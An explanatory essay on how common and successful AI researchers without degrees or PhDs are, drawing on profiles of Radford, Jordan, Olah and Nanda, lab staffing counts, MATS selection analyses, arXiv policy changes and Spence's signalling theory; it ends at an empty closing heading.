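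CLIP could sort pictures into categories it had not been trained to recognise. A user writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, it matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that network had trained on. Several of the twelve authors had doctorates, including Sutskever, Goh and Amanda Askell, whose doctorate is in philosophy.

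Radford left OpenAI in December 2024 to work independently. In April 2026 he, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist with a doctorate, released Talkie, a language model trained only on texts published before 1931. They did this partly to study whether a model can forecast events after its training data ends.

### Keller Jordan and a public test

Jordan is known for Muon, an optimiser that he and six others published in 2024 as a blog post with working code. An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's weights in response to its mistakes.

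During training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. These figures form the gradient. The simplest optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small random batch of text, so most optimisers also average over recent gradients, which is called momentum. Adam, the standard optimiser for the past decade, also adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

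Adam treats the weights as one long list. But most weights in a Transformer belong to grids, or matrices, and each matrix acts as a unit that turns one list of numbers into another. A proposed change to a matrix is also a matrix, made up of separate directions that each have their own strength. Jordan noticed that a few strong directions usually dominated the changes that Adam and similar methods made. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, which is called orthogonalising the matrix. Jordan guesses that this helps because some of the weak directions matter for learning.

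In symbols, an update G equals USVᵀ, where U and V describe the directions and S holds the strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ. Working out U, S and V exactly would take too long, so Muon scales the update until no strength exceeds 1 and then applies this formula five times:

φ(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A graphics chip can do this to the whole matrix with ordinary matrix multiplication, without calculating the individual strengths. Here is the effect on two directions that start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.05.

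| Times applied | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

One direction started 18 times as strong as the other, and they ended about 11% apart. Neither strength is exactly 1, but Jordan found that errors of around 30% did not harm training.

Many researchers have published optimisers that supposedly beat Adam. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher quoted in the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), calls them a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Jordan blames unfair comparisons, in which researchers tune their own method carefully and Adam carelessly.

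He tested Muon instead in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that grew out of code by the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. According to a copy of the rules on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, entrants compete to train a network in the shortest time to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. That loss corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

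In October 2024 Jordan replaced Adam with Muon in the contest's network and set a record, with training 35% faster. Seven different people set the next twelve records, and all of them kept Muon. This is strong evidence that Muon trains this network faster than well-tuned Adam, because Muon takes slightly longer per step. If better tuning could make Adam learn as much per step, any competitor could take the record by switching back to Adam. Readers therefore don't have to trust Jordan, as he pointed out, as long as some of his competitors know how to tune Adam and want the record.

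The contest used a small network, and Jordan said at the time that he didn't know whether Muon would work for much larger ones. Companies have since trained large models with it. According to NVIDIA, these include Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading Chinese open models. DeepSeek released another in 2026. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, now includes Muon and by default follows Jordan's version when setting the size of steps. But the gain may be smaller for big models. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found in 2025 that optimisers of this type trained models of 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned Adam, and models of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

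Muon was also the work of several people. The code release, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), lists Yuchen Jin and Jeremy Bernstein, who both have doctorates, among its authors. Jin ran larger tests and provided most of the computing time. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had already recommended the fast approximation in a paper on an older optimiser, and other researchers had tried orthogonalising updates as early as 2015.

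Academic mathematicians have since improved Muon's central formula, which originally used the same three coefficients at every step. Jordan had found them by trial and adjustment. Robert Gower of the Flatiron Institute, the numerical analyst David Persson and the doctoral student Noah Amsel worked out the best coefficients for each step. The record-setting entries now use their version, called Polar Express. The Simons Foundation, which runs the institute, gave the record as 1.23 minutes in August 2026, down from 45 minutes in May 2024.

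### How popular accounts blur the differences

Jordan, who now works at OpenAI, had published papers before Muon, contrary to the popular version of his story. His web page lists papers at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference, and he was the sole author of the 2024 paper. The page lists no degrees, which is enough to call him a researcher with no known doctorate but not to say he has no degree.

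Profiles of Radford are worse. *Alec Radford*, an entry on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com, lists a PhD from New York University and a bachelor's degree from Berkeley, but every better-sourced account of his education contradicts this. Prometheus Root's *Alec Radford*, from a list of more than 100 notable figures in AI, describes him as "fresh out of Olin College" when he joined OpenAI and adds that he "never finished a PhD". He had spent the years between Olin and OpenAI at Indico, and there is no sign that he ever started a doctorate, but a reader would probably conclude that he had graduated and then abandoned one. The same profile credits him with leading the image generator DALL-E, but Aditya Ramesh was the first author of that paper.

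Lists can also go out of date. Gomez was an undergraduate when he worked on the Transformer, so he is a fair example of what someone can do before getting a degree. He has since completed a doctorate at Oxford, so he no longer belongs on a list of researchers without one.

Gabriel Petersson is a clearer case, because he got a job at OpenAI without a college degree or even a high school diploma, according to Fore (2026), in *This high school dropout now makes six figures at OpenAI*. He reportedly joined the team behind its video generator, Sora. But he is known mainly for being hired, and he is not the lead author of any paper or model comparable to GPT or Muon, so his career is better evidence of whom OpenAI will employ than of what a person without a degree can contribute to a frontier model.

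## How common are such researchers?

Petersson's job at OpenAI made the news because it was unusual. Even a long list of such stories would not show how common researchers without degrees are, because journalists rarely cover the hiring of someone with a doctorate. Working out the rate requires counting everyone in some group. Few such counts are public, and most are small or informal.

### Counts of staff and trainees

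The best figures for a leading company come from *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's careers page in late 2026. It says that about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs and about half had no prior machine learning experience, and that "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". These are round numbers with no stated method, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to make all kinds of applicants feel welcome.

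An older count gives the same share. When Anthropic was young, one of its employees reviewed the backgrounds of 24 technical staff and posted the results in a comment under *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an Effective Altruism Forum article from about 2022. Twelve had PhDs, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None had a PhD in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people who did by the time the comment appeared. Among the other twelve, computer science was the most common subject of study, and one person had a GED, a certificate that Americans can earn by examination instead of finishing high school.

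The same article shows how much the answer depends on who is in the sample. Its author interviewed eleven safety researchers. Three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had a doctorate or were working on one. A reader thought this share of PhDs looked too high and checked three safety organisations, mostly through their websites and LinkedIn profiles. At Redwood Research, only one of eight research staff, not counting recent hires, had ever started a PhD. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, five of eleven had started one, and at the Alignment Research Center half had. Some of these people may not have finished, so the shares with a completed PhD could be lower.

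The highest figure, for Meta, is also the least reliable. In 2025 a social media user posted a list of 44 people supposedly on Meta's new superintelligence team, and attributed it to an anonymous employee. About 75% had PhDs and 70% were researchers, according to NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*. That would be 33 people with PhDs and about 31 researchers, so every researcher on the list could have had a doctorate. Meta was also offering huge sums to attract established people from its rivals, so the team is a poor guide to ordinary research staff elsewhere.

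Studies of other companies have mostly measured things other than researchers' degrees. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced 211 of the 223 people credited on five papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research that records authors' affiliations and citation counts but not their degrees. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with a median of 338 for the 265 authors listed on a report about OpenAI's o1 model.

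Those numbers suggest that the typical author at both companies had a real publication record, but a doctoral student or an experienced engineer could have one too. The numbers may be too high for DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston found that its authors' current employers included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, so the catalogue may have confused some DeepSeek staff with other people of the same name.

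Business Insider's *New ranking* used online profiles to find which universities OpenAI employees had attended, and Stanford came first. Such a ranking leaves out anyone who never went to university, and unless it separates graduates from dropouts, it counts someone who left Stanford after a year toward Stanford's total. Google DeepMind does not seem to have published comparable figures.

The most carefully collected figures come from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had taken part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%, so very few respondents, if any, had no degree. 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, whether in a job, in an internship or independently.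 People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence about those who stayed than about all participants.

MATS also published the education of all 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme, so no replies are missing. Of these participants, 90% had no PhD, but that includes the about 18% who were still studying for one. Two people (3%) had no college education.

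### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements show what employers say they want, which may differ from whom they hire. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had more than 450 openings in the United States and that few explicitly required a degree. Most of those jobs were not in research, so this is not strong evidence that AI researchers don't need degrees. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the openings in early March and classed only 7% of OpenAI's and 12% of Anthropic's as research. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies.

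OpenAI deliberately recruits new PhDs, but it also advertises research jobs that are open to people without a doctorate. Its general advertisement, *Research Scientist*, names no degree. OpenAI asks instead for a record of new ideas in machine learning, shown by "first author publications or projects". For alignment research, it asks in *Researcher* for a PhD "or equivalent experience in research". Its 2026 early-career advertisement, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, lists olympiad results and independent projects among the ways to show ability. OpenAI also advertised a separate post, *Research Scientist, PhD*, for people who were finishing a doctorate or had just finished one.

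Anthropic's requirements are inconsistent even within a single advertisement. *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, for a job developing the company's next language models, lists an "advanced degree (MS or PhD)" among the qualifications, but later requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". The second rule looks like a company-wide minimum, because the advertisement for Anthropic's fellowship programme (Anthropic, 2026) gives almost the same one for all full-time roles: a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience".

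The most likely explanation is that the pretraining team would prefer someone with a master's or a doctorate, while the company as a whole is willing to consider people without any degree. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. None of this shows how often someone without a degree gets the job.

### No PhD, no degree and no technical training

These three descriptions apply to groups of very different sizes.

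About half of Anthropic's technical staff have no PhD, and 80% of the MATS alumni who replied to the survey had none, so a doctorate doesn't seem necessary for serious work on AI. The share without one probably varies by role, though. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers could apply immediately for roles contributing to experiments, but it describes a place on a top machine learning PhD programme as a route to leading research. Anthropic's figure covers both engineers and researchers, who by the company's account do much of each other's work, so it doesn't show how many of the people who choose research directions have doctorates.

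Having no degree at all is much less common. Apparently only one of the 24 people at the young Anthropic had none. In the MATS programme, two of the 63 participants had no college education, and at least four others were undergraduates who had yet to finish a degree. These numbers are so small that one more person with no college education would have raised that share of the MATS group from 3% to about 5%. They are still consistent with Anthropic's "plenty". In a technical staff of 1,000, 2% would be 20 people, which a recruiter could fairly call plenty, and the company may have been including people in non-technical jobs. People without degrees also include dropouts such as Olah, so they are a larger group than people who never went to college.

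Lacking technical training is different from lacking a degree. Anthropic has said that half its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience, but that half could include a physicist with a doctorate and ten years of programming. In the early count, most of the PhDs were in physics. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many of the people without machine learning experience also lack a PhD, so the share of its technical staff who lack both could be anywhere from zero to half.

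Yudkowsky's defenders can cite the half of Anthropic's technical staff without PhDs, but most of those people probably have a bachelor's or master's degree, often in a technical subject. Yudkowsky is more comparable to the much smaller number of researchers who have no degree and are not studying for one, and even they passed an employer's or a programme's tests of technical ability.

### Selection on success

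Even a perfect count of a company's staff would not show how likely a person without a PhD is to succeed, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome.

Suppose that a laboratory has 100 research jobs and 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 have PhDs.

| | Applicants | Hired | Share of new staff | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a PhD | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
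| Without a PhD | 9,000 | 50 | 50% | 0.56% |

A visitor to the laboratory would see as many people without PhDs as with them, and might conclude that a PhD makes no difference. In fact an applicant with a PhD was nine times as likely to get a job. The general rule is

ratio of success rates = (staff with PhDs ÷ staff without) ÷ (applicants with PhDs ÷ applicants without)

which here is (50 ÷ 50) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 9,000) = 9. If only 500 people without PhDs had applied and 50 of them had got jobs, their success rate would have been 10%, twice that of the PhDs, and the staff would have looked exactly the same.

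Anthropic's staff are split about evenly between people with and without PhDs, so the first part of the formula is about 1 and the result depends on how many of each applied. If three people without PhDs applied for every one with a PhD, those with PhDs were hired at three times the rate. If the applicants were also split evenly, a PhD gave no advantage. Anthropic has not published the number of applicants of each kind, so its figure of one half doesn't show how much a PhD helps, if at all.

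Lists of famous researchers have the same problem, but worse. Olah, Radford and Jordan are on them because their work succeeded. Somebody who left university, studied machine learning alone for three years and then gave up does not appear on them, and nobody knows, even roughly, how many such people there were for every Olah.

Selection can also make the people who do get in look unusually good. In November 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, advised promising students to drop out and join AI laboratories at once, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Brown said that he had hired people who left university before completing their final undergraduate year and that their work was exceptional. There is no reason to doubt this, but one would expect it even if dropping out were usually a bad idea. If a laboratory hires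 anyone with a doctorate who scores above 60 on its tests, but hires dropouts only if they score above 80, the dropouts it hires will probably be better than its average employee, however badly the ones it rejects scored.

Brown's advice was also partly about timing. He has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, but he explained that he studied before the current boom, and he expects AI to keep advancing quickly for the next two years. A student who already has an offer from a laboratory might sensibly take this advice, but it is much riskier for one who would have to drop out before looking for a job.

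### What it would take to find the real rates

The most useful missing information is the education of the applicants who were turned down. MATS accepted 15% of the 429 people who applied for its winter programme, including two with no college education. Those two would be half of such applicants if only four applied, but about 3% if 60 did, so we can't tell whether people without a college education were accepted far more or far less often than average. MATS and the large companies could presumably work this out from their application forms and publish it without naming anybody.

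Anyone counting these researchers would need to count them by role, since a laboratory may freely hire engineers without degrees and still prefer research leads with doctorates. They would also need to separate current students from graduates, and people who left a degree unfinished from people who never started one. Otherwise a doctoral student two months from finishing and someone who left school at thirteen would both be counted as having no PhD.

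Even these hiring rates would partly measure employers' preferences. If recruiters favour doctorates, applicants with doctorates will get more offers whether or not they would do better work. To separate recruiters' preferences from the quality of applicants' work, a laboratory could ask experts to grade applicants' research without seeing their education, and then compare the grades of people with and without degrees.

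This would still miss everyone who never applied. To find out what share of people who teach themselves AI research end up doing it well, somebody would have to pick a large group at the start, such as everyone who enrolled in a free online course in one year, and follow all of them, including those who stopped, for five or ten years. Nobody appears to have done this.

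## What gets a researcher without a degree hired and published?

Nobody knows how many people have taught themselves AI research without succeeding, but several who did succeed have described how they entered the field. Their accounts help show whether the field does without credentials or uses different ones. Olah gave the most detailed account in the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, where he described a series of established people who each decided he was worth some of their time.

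### Olah's route to Google

The Thiel Fellowship came first, in 2012, and supported him for two years. He valued the approval more than the money. He spent about a year on open-source software for 3D printers, which he now thinks wasn't very useful, and then switched to machine learning.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Olah knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to practise the material. Olah attended, and for six months or a year Nielsen treated him much like one of his own graduate students. Olah says this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. He got close supervision from an experienced scientist, one of the main things a doctorate provides, without enrolling anywhere.

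He then began writing to laboratories to ask if he could visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advertised for PhD students, Olah spent about a week on a single email to him. Olah got a place on the doctorate without a bachelor's degree, but declined it. He gave talks to research groups about results he calls only "modestly interesting". After one of these talks, at Google, the senior engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

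Olah says that 99% of the many emails he now gets from strangers are terrible. Some ask him to do their homework. He advises people to choose a slightly less famous researcher, read that person's papers closely, and send an email they could only have written after reading them. Such an email is a small sample of the sender's work, and the recipient can judge it without knowing where the sender studied.

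He also entered the field early, when Google Brain had about 30 people, and he says that the field's small size and fast growth made it easier to enter. His mix of skills was unusual too. He thinks that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining illustration with knowledge of machine learning, though he was not exceptional at either alone. Many of his early contributions were drawings that made hard ideas clear.

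Once Olah worked at Google, the job itself became a credential. Doctoral students assumed he had a PhD, called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his interns. One university encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him. He took this as a sign that institutions care more about results than about where someone studied. It probably is, but by then he also had a well-known employer.

Immigration law was less flexible. Olah is Canadian, and during the fellowship he had no visa to live in the United States, so he could only visit the San Francisco Bay Area. He says almost all American visas require an undergraduate degree, so he ended up on one that doesn't, for people of "extraordinary ability". The H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, lets three years of specialised experience replace each missing year of university, but replacing a whole degree takes twelve years of experience,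 which a twenty-year-old can't have. To qualify for the extraordinary ability visa, a scientist without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as lesser awards, press coverage, scholarly articles and an important role at a distinguished organisation.

Olah thinks nearly everyone who asks him whether to go to university should go. He believes most people lack the self-discipline to work alone. In his view, the best test for skipping university is whether someone has already finished a large project unprompted and can afford to support themselves. Some of the people he saw thrive as Thiel Fellows had completed a bachelor's degree before they turned 20. He also underestimated how much easier university makes it to form friendships and relationships, and he considers losing that a significant drawback.

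### Leaving a PhD early

Nanda gave similar advice about doctorates in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He called it "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD once they have started one. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, so he thinks a student who gets a better research job has already got what they needed from it and should leave. Nanda had recently persuaded Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability, to drop out a few years early and join his team at DeepMind. Engels's research had already convinced Nanda, so finishing the degree would not have helped Engels get the job.

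But Engels did that research while he was a doctoral student. Nanda also thinks a PhD is often the better place to learn the important skill of setting a new research agenda. Supervisors tend to let students work on whatever they like, while managers in industry more often want help with an existing plan. He says some of the people he most respects recommend a doctorate for this reason. Supervision varies a lot in quality in both settings, and the most famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have no time. Olah likewise tells people to compare the particular groups they could join, whether or not they would earn a PhD there.

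Writing in public helped Nanda's own career. To get over his perfectionism, he set out to publish a blog post every day for a month, and Wiblin credits those posts with helping to start the field of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to be an ordinary member of the team, but he took over the team when its leader stepped down, despite having no management experience. He attributes his success mostly to luck, and partly to having given himself many chances to get lucky.

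Daniel Ziegler took a more deliberate route. He dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford and spent about six weeks preparing to apply to OpenAI, largely by reimplementing published papers, and OpenAI hired him. To reimplement a paper, a programmer writes new code from the published description and checks whether it gives the same results. This is good training because the correct results are already known, so a mistake usually shows up as a worse score. It also produces code that an employer can read. In 2019 Ziegler was first author of an early OpenAI paper on training language models from human preferences. He is a poor example of someone without credentials, though, because Stanford had already admitted him to a PhD program.

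### How MATS chooses people

Fellowships now offer a more organised version of what Nielsen did for Olah. For autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks of research with mentors from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, plus housing, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Adults of any background can apply, with or without experience in AI safety. But MATS estimates that it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, so a place has itself become a credential.

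In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. They thought this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. The reason was that senior staff were scarce, and an organisation with nobody free to train a new recruit has to avoid hiring the wrong one. Praise from professors counted for little because, as one complaint went, every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it supplies the kind of reference these employers wanted, but the conclusion fits how Dean and Nanda hired.

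The best evidence on how MATS selects people is a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026, almost certainly the work of MATS (2026) itself. They use confidential application data and describe one step in labelling referees as "Sanyu-side". MATS's staff profile, *Sanyu Rajakumar*, lists his job as running the application process. A remark that one problem had been "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The written summaries don't always match the tables, which are safer to rely on.

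About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the others. For experimental research, the grade was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

About 600 people went forward, groups of mentors ranked the applicants they liked, and MATS made about 120 offers. The scoring formula has no separate term for a degree, though a degree could still have raised the grade for research skills. That grade counts in full if the applicant's experience bears directly on the mentors' work, but only 60% if the experience is distant. An 8 out of 10 earned in a distant subject would become 4.8, below a 6 earned in AI safety, so a doctorate in a distant field could count for less than a modest AI safety project.

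Earlier applicants also took a general coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they got in and how mentors rated them during the programme. The measure for admission is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The measure for mentor ratings is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the mentors put people in the same order as the test, −1 if they reversed it, and about zero if the two orders are unrelated.

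| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Got in | AUC for getting in | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | −0.11 (57 people) |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | −0.18 (70 people) |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | +0.02 (71 people) |

Test scores predicted admission to MATS fairly well, partly because reviewers could see them. They were no use for predicting which fellows their mentors would rate highly. The correlation averaged about −0.09 across the three cohorts, give or take 0.15, so a strong positive link among fellows is unlikely.

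The author's conclusion that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight goes a bit too far, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose a programme marks coding and research judgement out of ten and admits everyone with a total of at least 12. Somebody with 4 for coding must then have at least 8 for judgement, while somebody with 9 for coding needs only 3. Among those admitted, the weaker coders would tend to have better judgement, so the coding test could look worthless even if coding skill helped everybody. MATS's test might still be good at identifying applicants who would have struggled.

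In 2026, when MATS used a different coding test, the AUC was only 0.61, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* That figure covers only people who had reached the final stage, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The test did help some applicants whom the main grade would have excluded. Mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced by a special route based on coding scores, and none of the 14 lowest-graded people who advanced the normal way, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*

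MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* provides the closest evidence on degrees. It tested whether features of fellows' applications, including level of education, predicted their mentors' ratings, and found no strong predictor that held in all three cohorts. This is mild evidence against the idea that people with higher degrees make better fellows. It is very little evidence about people with no degree, who were probably almost absent, as they were from the winter 2023–24 programme.

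The samples were also tiny. The written summary says applications could explain under 25% of the variation in ratings, but the table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. The 8% could easily be noise, because with 57 people, three to five columns of random numbers would "explain" 5–9% of the variation on average. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the author looked at later publications instead of ratings. The best predictor in the two most recent cohorts was the reviewers' score for past publications, and education was again among the predictors.

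Referees seem to matter more for getting in. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The second figure is artificially low because it includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had failed an earlier stage. Mentors ranked 11.5% of all applicants with two referees. The summary describes referees from government as a disadvantage, but in the table applicants with one did 3.9 percentage points better than those without.

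It is less clear that applicants with the right referee make better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows. Mentors rated those with a referee from an AI safety organisation about a third of a point higher, on a scale of roughly one to ten, and those with a referee from academic machine learning half a point lower. Both gaps could be chance, and the first referee's affiliation didn't help predict ratings once the author accounted for the reviewers' scores. Applicants who already know people in AI safety may simply find it easier to get in, which would put self-taught outsiders at a disadvantage even though nobody asks them for a degree.

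Nanda chooses his own trainees at MATS differently. In 2024 he relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. In 2026 his trainees included 14 people who had failed the main grading, and 8 of them ended up on a mentor's list, mostly his own. He evidently saw something in them that the grading had missed or undervalued. The programme had only just begun in May, so it was too early to judge from their work whether he was right.

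*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who joined OpenAI's group in autumn 2026, shows how uneven the process can feel. The applicant had no machine learning experience to put on a CV and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed low compared with the scores others reported. Eight of the nine groups rejected the application. The ninth offered an interview, mainly because of an essay that proposed a research project in detail, and later offered a place. The applicant did have a degree in mathematics and computer science, three research papers and an internship at a large technology company. Accepting the offer meant giving up a place on a master's course.

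When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills came first, although the written summary describes connections and the CV as dominating the list. But the other three answers, with 75 mentions in total, all make someone more credible to employers.

### Publishing without an institution

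Publishing is easier than getting hired, since anyone can put an essay and some code online. Jordan released Muon that way and now works at OpenAI. Nanda first described his work on modular addition in a blog post in 2022, and the version he wrote with colleagues passed peer review at ICLR the next year.

Olah also helped to found a journal, Distill, which published unusually clear explanations of machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. He compares research to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller by adding new results. He thinks much of the climb is unnecessary and comes from bad explanations and clumsy notation, which he calls research debt. A field with less of it would be easier to enter without years of formal study. Two of Olah's best-known articles, *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, appeared in Distill, which he helped to run. Its editors paused the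 journal indefinitely in 2021.

Conferences don't require a degree either. The main machine learning conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names, so a reviewer can't easily mark a paper down because its author lacks a doctorate. This protection is imperfect because authors often post their papers online under their names before the review is over. Reviews are also inconsistent. Olah recalled an experiment in which NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, and a paper that one committee accepted had only about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other. At a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, choosing papers at random would make that chance 25%.

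Many machine learning researchers skip conferences and post their papers only on arXiv, a free online archive where moderators check that papers are suitable but nobody reviews them. People without an institution are most likely to meet a formal barrier here, because authors need an endorsement before they first submit to a subject area. An email address from a recognised university or laboratory was normally enough until 21 January 2026. Since then, a new author with such an address has also needed either an earlier arXiv paper in the field or a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guidance for mathematicians, authors qualify for automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher can therefore have papers on arXiv and still not qualify.

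Personal endorsers need to have published a certain number of recent papers in the field. They are supposed to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basics of the subject, but unlike peer reviewers, they don't have to check that the work is correct. The new rule treats a first-year doctoral student at Stanford and a self-taught programmer the same if neither has published before, but the student has a supervisor who can quickly endorse them, while the programmer has to write to strangers. Olah's advice about emails applies here too.

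The rules at arXiv have tightened because AI tools have made papers so quick to write. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024, and nearly 9,000 support requests as a result. In July CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked text from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a year's suspension. On 1 October arXiv also limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi (2026) objected that the speed of science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators can spare. The cap shouldn't affect most people who work alone, because few finish more than two papers a month without a lot of help from AI.

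A change from the autumn of 2025 matters more to people who write about AI risk. The computer science section of arXiv now accepts review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. An independent researcher who reverse engineers a small network can still post the paper there before peer review if someone endorses them. But an independent researcher or a professor who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everybody must first get the paper accepted by a journal or conference.

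## What does a degree still tell you once you can see the work?

Using a degree to choose between two equally good essays makes sense only if the degree carries information the essays don't. Whether it does depends on why degrees are informative, and economists have two main theories. According to human capital theory, studying for a degree teaches people useful skills. According to signalling theory, a degree would be informative even if the course taught nothing, because able people find it easier to get one.

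### Why a degree can be informative

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains signalling with a small invented example. An employer faces two groups of workers and can't tell them apart before hiring. The less able are worth 1 to the employer and the more able are worth 2. Anyone can get an amount of education, y, but it doesn't make them better at the job. It costs the less able y and the more able y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

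Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't bother. A more able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so they get the education. The employer then finds that every educated worker is worth 2 and every other worker is worth 1, and so has no reason to change the rule. This works for any threshold y* in the range

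1 < y* < 2

If the threshold were below 1, the less able would get the education too, and if it were above 2, even the more able wouldn't. Raising it within that range doesn't sort people any better and only increases the cost to the more able. If the two groups are the same size, all the workers would be better off with no education and a flat wage of 1.5.

The example depends on education being easier for able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also showed that a useless requirement can survive. If it is easy enough for everyone to meet, everyone meets it, because employers would think badly of anyone who didn't.

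The theory also helps to show when a missing degree is weak evidence of low ability. Spence noted that what people give up to get a degree varies at random, which stops employers from sorting them perfectly. Yudkowsky left school, and Olah left university, for reasons other than failing, so their missing degrees are weaker evidence about their ability than failed exams would be. In AI, abler students may even give up more to finish a degree. A doctoral student with a job offer from DeepMind, such as Josh Engels, gives up more by staying at university than a student with no offer. If enough of the best students leave early, a finished PhD will become a weaker sign of ability.

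Spence also pointed out that a signal can work for only some jobs, because how hard it is to get may depend on abilities that other jobs don't need. People who are good at running experiments probably find a machine learning PhD easier than most people do, but people with good judgement about catastrophe may not.

A wrong belief about people without degrees can also last indefinitely. An employer who never hires them never sees how well they would have done, so nothing corrects the belief. Readers who refuse to open an essay by someone without a degree are in the same position.

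Signalling theory allows for education to be useful, as Spence said. In a later survey, he listed measuring the size of the signalling effect, "if any", among the aims of research. A degree gives a reader some reason to favour someone whether it signals ability or teaches skills, but the two theories differ about what a self-taught person is missing. If degrees mostly signal ability, Olah missed little more than a certificate. If they mostly teach skills, he had to learn those skills elsewhere, as he did from Michael Nielsen, and people who never find such a teacher may have gaps.

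### Putting the degree and the work together

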